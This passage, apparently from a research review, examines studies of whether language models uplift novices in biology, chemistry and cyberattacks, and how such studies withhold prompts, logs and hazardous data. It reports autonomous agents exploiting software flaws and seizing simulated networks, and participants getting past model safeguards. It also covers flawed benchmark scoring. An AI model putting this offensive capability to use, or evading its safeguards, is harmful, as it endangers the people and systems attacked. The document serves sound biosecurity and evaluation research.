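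The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Because the tasks proved harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make the very large effect that many experts expected look unlikely.

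Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

The model group did better on most of the finer measures. The paper reports that this group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. The model group also succeeded at cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison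 excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the weak effect is that novices lack tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. A novice may read a perfect description of sterile technique and still contaminate the cells. On this view, better models would not help novices much, because they would still lack the practical skill.

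*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, complicates that view. It re-examines the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right materials from a list before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, so most appeared to have failed during the hands-on work.

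But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people who requested anything used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used an unsuitable method, which left only 29 with a workable plan. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates how everyone would have done with a correct plan. Still, many participants had already gone wrong at a step that required no manual skill and that a good model should have handled.

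Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is plausible, but novices may not ask for the better advice or follow it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of novices learned cell culture from the internet alone. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked.

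### A large effect on written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means done on a computer, and participants did no laboratory work. They worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

The researchers recruited two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds in fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants could consult several at once. Participants working without models could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated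 summaries.

The abstract says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds rather than success rates:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is accuracy with models and *p*₀ is accuracy without them. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. That is still a large effect, although they got most questions wrong.

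On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who had the internet but no models averaged 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed this comparison. The comparison is loose because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the study was designed to give novices ample time.

Models did not help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed a model's main advantage, finding the right information. This explanation is uncertain because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

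On most of the tests, models alone outscored novices using them. About 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers, but novices are poorly equipped to tell a good answer from a bad one. Participants with models were also overconfident. When they said they were completely sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for participants without models.

The study's main weakness is its sample. All the written questions depended on ten people, and some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used the models better than most novices would. In the study, 89.6% of participants gave no indication of difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The abstract overstates this result by saying that they reported little difficulty, when some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

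### Why both results can be right

Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the combined estimate from the laboratory trial has an upper limit of 2.62, while accuracy in the computer study rose about three and a half times. Both studies used the generation of models available in mid-2025, so a difference in model generation doesn't explain the gap either.

The tasks were very different, however. A person can pass on a model's correct answer to a virology question without understanding it, but growing cells, even with correct instructions, takes days of work without a serious mistake. A laboratory task also involves many decisions, and one wrong choice of materials can waste all the later work. Even within the laboratory trial, models seemed to help most with cell culture, where they could supply standard step-by-step instructions, and least with DNA assembly, where they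 often gave wrong advice.

Professional scientists see a similar pattern. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Inexperience therefore can't fully explain the gap.

How well people used the models probably mattered too. In the laboratory trial, 40% of people with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem with their cells. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result.

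*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure. The computer study mostly covers finding information and solving problems on paper. The laboratory trial covers all five skills, but its main outcome combines them into a single yes-or-no result.

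### Planning trials with newer models

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published a much larger planning study in July 2026. Its 527 participants, who had little relevant training, wrote hypothetical plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some had a model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with a model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

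The biology part had 139 participants and found no "material uplift" in plans written with the model compared with those written without it. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biology cases, well above the study's 10% threshold for concern. A study without a comparison group would have reported only the 19%.

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. A finding of "no material uplift" therefore does not rule out a smaller benefit, or one that appeared only when people started from scratch. Only the radiological field met the standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

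Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports a smaller trial comparing the company's new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Ten novices per model had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only the model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The scores are reassuring about these novices, but only one of ten scores for Beam was non-zero, which gives a Wilson interval of about 2% to 40% for the rate of non-zero scores. The trial also had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift in the usual sense. A test on which almost everyone scores zero also can't distinguish a useless model from one that gets people halfway. Reflection had begun laboratory trials of more capable models by then.

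Developers also use evidence other than human trials. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This does not contradict the 2025 laboratory trial, which tested much older models, but it shows how quickly a trial's result can become a poor guide to current risk.

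### Harmless stand-ins and unpublished questions

The laboratory trial used tasks chosen to limit the hazard. Participants produced a virus that does not cause disease and cannot replicate on its own. The tasks used unrelated materials, so their products did not combine into anything dangerous. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and safety officers supervised participants throughout.

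Because the tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues could describe them, state exactly what counted as success, and release their analysis code. Gopal and colleagues, who had asked participants in 2023 about a real pathogen, had to redact the key items from their results. An advisory board for the laboratory trial assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association that helped pay for the trial, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

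Developers also use stand-ins when they test models without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which its model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

The computer study used questions that dealt directly with sensitive topics, so Zhang and colleagues limited the hazard mainly by keeping the questions private and publishing summary results. They acknowledge in their impact statement that the finding itself is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it tells people that models can make up for missing expertise. They argue that hiding it would have left governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared, and that the paper contains no instructions anyone could use.

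The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are not published, so other researchers need its makers' cooperation, much as they would under managed access. Restricting the questions has a scientific benefit as well as a safety benefit, because a model can't learn the answers from a website and a participant can't look them up. Two of the eight tests in the computer study were public, and a few participants found some of those questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the two early. But outsiders cannot judge whether a restricted question is well written, or whether answering it would help anyone do harm.

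According to Active Site, the trial's stand-in virus is easier to make than some that cause disease, and the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid detection. The success rates therefore probably overstate what a novice could achieve alone. It is less clear whether they overstate the uplift, because models may be especially useful at the stages the trial left out, or no use at all. The participants were paid volunteers on a fixed schedule, whereas someone with a real motive might persist for years and work with people who have the skills they lack.

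### Whether the evidence is still immature

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, presented at the FAccT conference in 2025, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on whether AI increases biological risk. They found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. They concluded that, on the available evidence, current models posed no immediate risk.

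The criticism of methods applies less than it used to. The laboratory trial had a registered plan, random assignment, blinded assessment and public code, while earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short. Gupta and colleagues defined in advance what would count as a material effect, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results later. The other criticisms still apply in part. The largest laboratory trial was too small to answer its main question, and companies still run some of the trials of their own models.

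The conclusion about immediate risk has held up less well, because it concerned the models of the time. The 2026 evidence does not refute it for those models, and the laboratory trial if anything supports it, since mid-2025 models had no clear effect on whether novices completed the work. But the trial provides little evidence about models that give better advice, and Anthropic no longer rules out that its own models could provide meaningful help.

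The laboratory trial also excluded anyone with substantial experience of its main techniques, and the planning study excluded people who had completed a relevant degree. Neither can therefore address the worry Oliver Crook raised about the classroom exercise, that models might help trained scientists move into unfamiliar fields. Such scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, and are better able to notice when a model is wrong.

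## What withholding cost other researchers

The main studies differed widely in what they released and in what outsiders could still obtain.

| Study | Public | Held back | Who could get it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test websites (Fang and colleagues, February 2024) | Flaw types, scores | Prompt, document titles, code | Researchers | On request |
| One-day flaws (Fang and colleagues, April 2024) | Named flaws, framework, costs | Prompt, code, logs | Anyone who asked (prompt only) | None stated |
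| Teams of agents (Zhu and colleagues) | Named flaws, design, prompt outlines | Prompts, code, logs | Nobody | No route offered |
| CVE-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | Tasks, scoring code | Nothing stated | Everyone | None |
| Cybench and BountyBench | Tasks, agents | Nothing stated | Everyone | None |
| CyberGym | Tasks, code | Inputs for new flaws | Maintainers | Public after a patch or 90 days |
| Coscientist | Simplified code, some outputs | Full code, prompts | Journal reviewers, through a web application | Public after US regulation |
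| ChemCrow | Part of the code, experiments | Several tools | Nobody | No route offered |
| MIT classroom exercise | Summary of answers | Conversations | Nobody | No detailed records kept |
| Llama 2 study | Results chart, excerpts | Checklist items, full logs | Readers with "legitimate interests" | Case by case |
| Computer-based biology study | Summary results | Restricted questions | Other researchers | Consent of the test's makers |

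The fullest releases came from groups that built benchmarks, which are of little use to anyone who cannot run them.

### What each missing layer hides

A reader who has only a success rate must take it on trust. With a list of tasks, the reader can look up each flaw and judge how hard it was, as Rohlf did with the one-day study. Other groups can also use the list to rebuild the test, but this takes time. The Illinois group later spent 5 to 24 hours on each flaw in CVE-Bench. At that rate, another group would need 75 to 360 hours to rebuild the 15 one-day flaws. Other groups can't rebuild the test in the February 2024 paper, because the Illinois group made its own websites and described each flaw only briefly.

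When a paper describes an agent's architecture but withholds the prompt, other researchers can build a similar agent only by writing their own prompt. Without the original, they can't tell how much of the reported success came from the model and how much from the prompt.

The February paper gives some idea of how much withheld material can matter. GPT-4 exploited 11 flaws with the detailed prompt and the documents, but only two without them. GPT-3.5 exploited one with everything supplied. The material the group kept private therefore accounted for nine of GPT-4's successes, almost as many as the ten gained by replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The April paper reports no such test of its prompt, so nobody outside the group can tell how many of its 13 successes depended on it.

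Open studies have found similarly large effects. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) tested agents on 12 Linux machines, each with one flaw that let an ordinary user take full control. GPT-4-Turbo solved 33% of the tasks in the basic setup and 66% when it also kept a running summary of what it had learned. The team released its code, test machines and logs, so others can check where the improvement came from. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) also notes that an agent's memory, tools and division of work can affect results as much as the underlying model. Yet only 28% of the papers it covers compared their system with other agents, and only 26% tested it with parts removed.

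Without logs, an outsider can't verify that an exploit worked. In the one-day and team studies, the researchers judged success by hand from records they did not publish. Success can be hard to judge. In one run, the team system exploited a real flaw in a website, but not the one under test. The researchers reported this, and a later run exploited the right flaw. A less careful judge could have counted the first run as a success, and readers could not have detected the error without the logs.

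### An audit that needed open code

Automatic scoring can also go wrong, but other people can find the mistakes if the code is public. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the scoring did not reliably show whether an agent had completed the task. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or fail despite having it. On one customer-service benchmark, a program that returned only empty answers passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o.

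The auditors chose only open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm suspected faults. Kang, the senior researcher on the Illinois studies, helped lead the audit, which also covered his group's own CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues report that their checklist reduced CVE-Bench's overestimate of agents' performance by 33%, which their introduction describes as an absolute reduction. No agent in the original CVE-Bench paper scored as high as 33%, so the figure may refer to an unfinished version.

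Later users have benefited from this work. *CyberEvolver* used a corrected version of CVE-Bench. It also lists the original benchmark's scores as 12.5% with a description of the flaw and 10% without, which supports the lower of the two sets of figures in the CVE-Bench paper. Other researchers can't check and correct the group's 2024 experiments in the same way while the logs remain private, including the team study, whose reported scores changed between versions without explanation.

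### Comparisons that outsiders could not run

Happe, a security researcher at TU Wien in Vienna, and his co-authors mark all three Illinois agents "no sources/prompts" in a table of earlier systems. They write that the February paper's limited disclosure "prevents comparison to prior work", and that the three papers have less impact because they leave out essential parts.

Without the withheld details, other researchers had to assume that the February agent resembled their own earlier system, and to estimate some of the team system's success rates from the heights of bars in a chart. They also state that the one-day agent received exploit code along with each description, although the Illinois paper mentions only the description.

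*AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on another attacking agent, disputes the Illinois team study's use of "zero-day" because the prompts contained the official descriptions of the flaws. The Illinois study contradicts this, reporting that only a separate comparison agent had the descriptions and that it therefore had strictly more information than the team. Both accounts of the inputs are probably mistaken, but the group tailored the team's prompts to each flaw, for example to supply login details, and readers can't see what else the changes revealed. Publishing the prompts would have settled the dispute.

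The problem extends beyond one group. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on agents that carry out attacks. The papers often reused public hacking puzzles, which other people could generally obtain. Happe and Cito classify six test sets as self-built. Only one of these, Happe's own, was public. Two more, from the Illinois one-day and team studies, were reproducible because the papers named the flaws. The other three papers described their test sets only roughly.

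Seven papers in the review compared a new agent with an existing one. Five used PentestGPT, an openly released system from 2023, and two used their authors' own earlier work. No outside group in the review used an Illinois agent for comparison. Secrecy only partly explains this, because PentestGPT came out first and soon became well known. PentestGPT is also an awkward baseline because a person has to carry out its suggestions, so results vary with that person's skill.

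The Illinois group was able to run Stanford's Cybench agent alongside its own team system for CVE-Bench because Stanford had published it. Given a description of the flaw and five attempts, the Stanford agent solved 2.5% of the tasks. Stanford's researchers could not have run the Illinois team system on Cybench in 2024 without the Illinois group's help.

Other researchers can still build their own version, but the result is hard to interpret. If the copy does badly, the original claim may be wrong, or the copy may lack something important. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (2023), a study of software that recommends products, warns that unfaithful copies invalidate comparisons and that descriptions often omit important details. Agents are probably harder to copy faithfully, because a small change in wording can alter what a model does.

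### What happened to "available on request"

Two of the Illinois papers offered the prompt to people who asked. The later team paper made no such offer, even though its system was harder to reconstruct. There appears to be no public record of how many people asked for the prompt, whom the group turned down, or whether anyone used it to check the results. Happe and colleagues classify the prompts as unavailable and don't mention having requested them.

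An informal offer to share withheld material leaves the decision with the people whose work an applicant may want to criticise. It also depends on somebody still answering the email years later. If the group had published its criteria and the number of requests, readers could at least have judged whether the offer was of any use.

Openness also has scientific drawbacks. Happe and Cito warn that public tests eventually enter models' training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. They recommend varying details such as usernames and file paths, and adding markers that reveal whether a model was trained on the test. The restricted biology questions avoid this problem, but outsiders can't scrutinize them. The risk of contamination is a reason to protect test questions, but it doesn't justify withholding the logs of a finished experiment.

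### What conferences and journals require

USENIX Security, a leading academic conference on computer security, adopted an open science policy for its 2025 meeting. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) told authors to make their results publicly available or explain why they could not.

For 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on a check that the promised material was available. Authors who wanted to withhold material had to justify it at submission. If the reviewers disagreed, the authors had to share the material or lose their place at the conference. Valid reasons could include ethical concerns, such as those about exploits for zero-day flaws, but authors still had to publish everything except the sensitive part. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, breaking the rules leads to rejection even after conditional acceptance.

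Under the 2026 rules, a committee could also examine private material in confidence and certify that it worked and reproduced the paper's results. This check would have suited the Illinois experiments, because someone independent could have examined the prompt without readers seeing it.

Under these rules, the April 2024 paper would have needed stronger reasons for what it withheld. OpenAI's request might have justified withholding the prompt, but the reviewers could have insisted on a separate reason for withholding the code and logs.

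In its call for the 2027 meeting, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" among the reasons for not sharing material publicly, and asks authors to show such material to reviewers if at all possible. It no longer requires an appendix on ethics, though reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Under a similar rule for 2026, ACM CCS, another large security conference, requires authors to justify anything they can't share. Its examples of valid reasons include responsible disclosure and the risks of releasing adversarial methods.

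Machine-learning conferences can be more lenient. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors complete a checklist, which appears in papers such as *DiffPTS* (2026), an unrelated study of forecasting. The checklist encourages authors to release code but lets them answer "no". Reviewers can't reject a paper just because its code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. An author with a safety concern therefore needs no exception, so reviewers have no occasion under this rule to test the reason.

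The NeurIPS rule also gives researchers an incentive to publish a benchmark while keeping an agent private. The Illinois group did both, though it did not cite any conference's rules as the reason.

None of these policies applies to work that authors only post online. Happe and Cito list a conference or workshop for just four of the 19 papers they cover, and for none of the three from Illinois. The team paper did go through peer review, but nearly two years after its first version made the news.

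Among journals, *Nature* accepted Coscientist while its full code was private. *Science* took a harder line with a later study, at least at first.

### The scheme at *Science*

In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led study of proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI. It is relevant here because it used managed access much more fully than any study in the table, although it was not a university study and did not involve language-model agents.

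*Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, since the authors were trying to stop some people from reproducing it. His team had spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity specialists about what to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some participants wanted full openness, while others urged restraint.

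The authors published the paper but placed the sensitive material in the care of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. They sorted their data and code into tiers by potential hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, a middle tier holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds critical software. Researchers can therefore request only the material they need for a particular check.

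Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material and forbids them from disclosing it. IBBIS can lift restrictions if the risk declines, and the arrangement provides for transferring the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

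The editors of *Science* agreed to publish on these terms. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The agreement matters because it separates whether a result is reproducible from whether everyone may have the means to reproduce it, questions that authors usually answer together.

The scheme has clear advantages over "available on request". An outside committee makes the decision, applicants know what they must provide, and access doesn't depend on the authors keeping their jobs. However, the claim that it allows other scientists to replicate the work comes from its designers, and Microsoft's announcement includes no figures for applications, approvals or waiting times.

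The rules could also exclude useful critics. Rohlf and 1a3orn used public material to find weaknesses in agent and chatbot studies. Someone like 1a3orn, who does not reveal a name or employer, would struggle to pass an identity and affiliation check. A critic who passed might still be unable to publish the evidence for an objection, depending on the confidentiality agreement.

### Whether a small group could afford it

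Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage, distribution and the running of the scheme in perpetuity. Microsoft did not give the endowment's size in its announcement. The scheme also required legal agreements, experts' time to review applications, and weeks of discussion before publication. A professor with a few doctoral students could hardly arrange all of this for one paper.

An agent study may not need much of this, though. A permanent steward makes sense for biological information, which can remain dangerous for decades. Prompts written for one model may become much less useful as models change, so a group could set a date for releasing them instead of guarding them forever.

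USENIX recommends putting sensitive material in a restricted section of a public repository such as Zenodo, where people can apply for access. A small group could store its prompts and logs there for little or no money. Deciding whom to trust would be harder, and the group would be judging requests from its own critics.

An independent body serving many research groups could take over those decisions and spread the cost. IBBIS does this for one biological study, but none of the agent studies used an equivalent. Even without such a body, the Illinois group could have asked two or three outside researchers to inspect its logs in confidence and publish a short statement. That would have answered Rohlf's question about whether the agent had simply downloaded exploits, without releasing the prompt to anyone else.

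## Whether withholding kept the capability from others

Withholding part of a study succeeds if it leaves fewer people able to do harm, or if it delays them long enough for defences to improve. Nobody can observe what full publication would have led to, but the dates of later systems, the abilities of newer models and the tools attackers have used give some idea of what withholding achieved.

### When publication helps attackers more

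OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. Like other critics of the delay, they borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually disclose the flaws they find. In a 2020 analysis, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments hold in other fields.

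Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. One factor is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves. Another is whether they can apply what they read, which may take money, equipment or further knowledge. Both factors matter for defenders too, who also need a working remedy and a practical way to distribute it. The framework covers only security, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worthwhile for science.

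Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication is more likely to reduce security in AI research than in computer security. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch those. They discuss software and biology but not chemistry. Applied to the studies of agents and chatbots, their questions have different answers in each field:

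| Question | Software | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the withheld part elsewhere? | Often, because other groups publish similar agents | The software, probably | Much of it is public, but scattered and mixed with errors |
| What else would they need? | A model and a target | Materials, equipment and skill | Materials, equipment and skill |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, to test their own systems | Hardly, since a warning is enough for most | Some can, and authors can send it to them privately |
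| Is there a remedy? | A patch, if operators install it | Checks on orders and experiments | None for some viruses |

The case for openness is strongest in software, because patches remove the flaws that an agent exploits and owners can run the same agent on their own systems. Whether the code is published matters less in chemistry, because lack of code is not what stops most people from making a weapon, and the code is of little use to those trying to prevent it. Biology has the strongest case for withholding details, because the possible harm is greatest and there may be no remedy.

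### Comparable agents from other groups

A similar software agent was public before any of the Illinois papers. Happe and colleagues first posted their study of attacks on Linux machines in October 2023, four months before the Illinois group's paper on test websites, and they describe the Illinois approach as similar to their own. The two agents were not interchangeable, because the one from Happe's team started with an ordinary user's access to a machine, while the Illinois agent attacked websites from outside. But Happe's team did not need the Illinois prompt to build an agent that could break into systems.

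The closest later match to the Illinois study of one-day flaws is *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, which came out 17 months later, in September 2025. It describes CVE-GENIE, a multi-agent system that starts from a catalogue entry, sets up the flawed software and tries to produce a working attack. CVE-GENIE succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The Illinois agent exploited a higher share, 13 of 15, but people had already set up the flawed software for it. Because CVE-GENIE was tested on many more flaws, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate, about 48% to 54%, is much narrower than the Illinois agent's.

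CVE-GENIE's developers decided to release its code. They accepted that attackers might use it but wanted to "level the playing field for defenders". They included only flaws with a public patch and said this would prevent attackers from using the results against real systems. That claim is too strong, because some operators will not have installed the patch.

In September 2026, *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* described another system, TAILOR, which reproduces catalogued flaws at a mean cost of only $2.79 per flaw. Its claimed successes still needed checking. When its developers independently replayed 51 of them, they saw the effect again in 36.

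*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested 20 existing agents on three flaws, then the best three on 80 more. The agents had trouble adapting to their environments, and their attack code sometimes ran without triggering the flaw. By October 2025, then, many agents were available, and making one reliable was harder than finding one.

None of these systems is a strict re-implementation, meaning one rebuilt independently from a published description. They show that other groups reached similar abilities, but not that those groups could have reproduced the Illinois scores. The 17 months before CVE-GENIE also do not measure the delay, because a research group may publish long after its system first works, and an attacker who builds an agent has no reason to announce it.

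Two groups described chemistry agents in April 2023, so more than one team could come up with the basic idea. Coscientist's developers stated that others could reproduce its outcomes with existing software, but neither the timing of the two papers nor the chemistry agents that followed is evidence for or against that claim.

### Newer models with no special instructions

In the February 2024 experiment, GPT-4 relied heavily on the detailed prompt and the documents. If newer models can succeed without them, withholding the 2024 prompt no longer does much to keep the capability from others.

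The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level security tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But the simulated company had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten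 attempts.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI gave the agents only an objective. The agents formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429.

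AISI attached many caveats to the result. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a real organisation. It had automated protection but no staff responding to alarms, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI also thought that better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Expert instructions may therefore still help, though the models no longer depend on them as GPT-4 did.

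AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in security, which ordinary customers cannot do. Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do without a special prompt, but not what an attacker could get them to do as an ordinary OpenAI customer. The developer's control over access is now the most important barrier for the leading models.

That barrier may not last long either. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5. By June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was on a par with it on a range of security benchmarks. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, expects safeguards to fail in the long run because people will pass around small open models that have none. He considers such models "just as good" as the leading ones, but the evidence does not support so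 strong a claim. Lawfare judged Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026, less capable than the leading models released about two months earlier. It thought open models were improving quickly but mainly sped up experts' work.

The evidence from biology and chemistry is less direct. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, and Active Site's trial found no clear effect on how many novices completed its laboratory tasks. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* reports that models also outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of chemistry and biology knowledge. These tests don't involve running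 reactions, so they provide little evidence of whether a new model could do Coscientist's laboratory work without Coscientist's code.

### A research prototype mistaken for crime

In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET (2025) found the program, which it named PromptLock, on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET had not seen PromptLock used in any attack and suspected that it was a proof of concept or unfinished.

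The program came from New York University. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype that uses a language model to plan and carry out a whole ransomware attack, writing new malicious code each time it runs. They wanted to show that openly available models could do this and to give defenders signs to watch for.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during testing and that ESET did not know where it came from. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers then contacted the press to explain that the suspicious file was theirs. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned this two days after its announcement. In an update dated September 3, ESET said only that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples, and it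 still described them as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

The program appears to have caused no actual harm, according to OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. But the mix-up showed that researchers can choose a paper's contents carefully and still overlook that uploading a test file may reveal more. The prompts were stored inside the program, so anyone who obtained the file could have obtained them too, and leaving them out of a paper afterwards would not have protected them.

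The team could have avoided the confusion by testing on a private scanner. If it needed VirusTotal, it could have marked the file as research and told the main security companies beforehand, much as researchers do in coordinated disclosure. Either precaution would have taken little effort. Such mistakes can also lead news outlets to report a research exercise as evidence of what criminals are doing.

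Criminals did not need the prototype to make ransomware with a language model. The same Infosecurity Magazine article describes someone who used Claude, a commercial model, to develop and distribute several versions of real ransomware.

### What attackers used in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 assessment, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open models. Data from Anthropic fit that prediction. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of misuse had used AI to write malware, while 6.5% had used it to move through networks they had already broken into. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so attackers who chose other models are missing from these figures.

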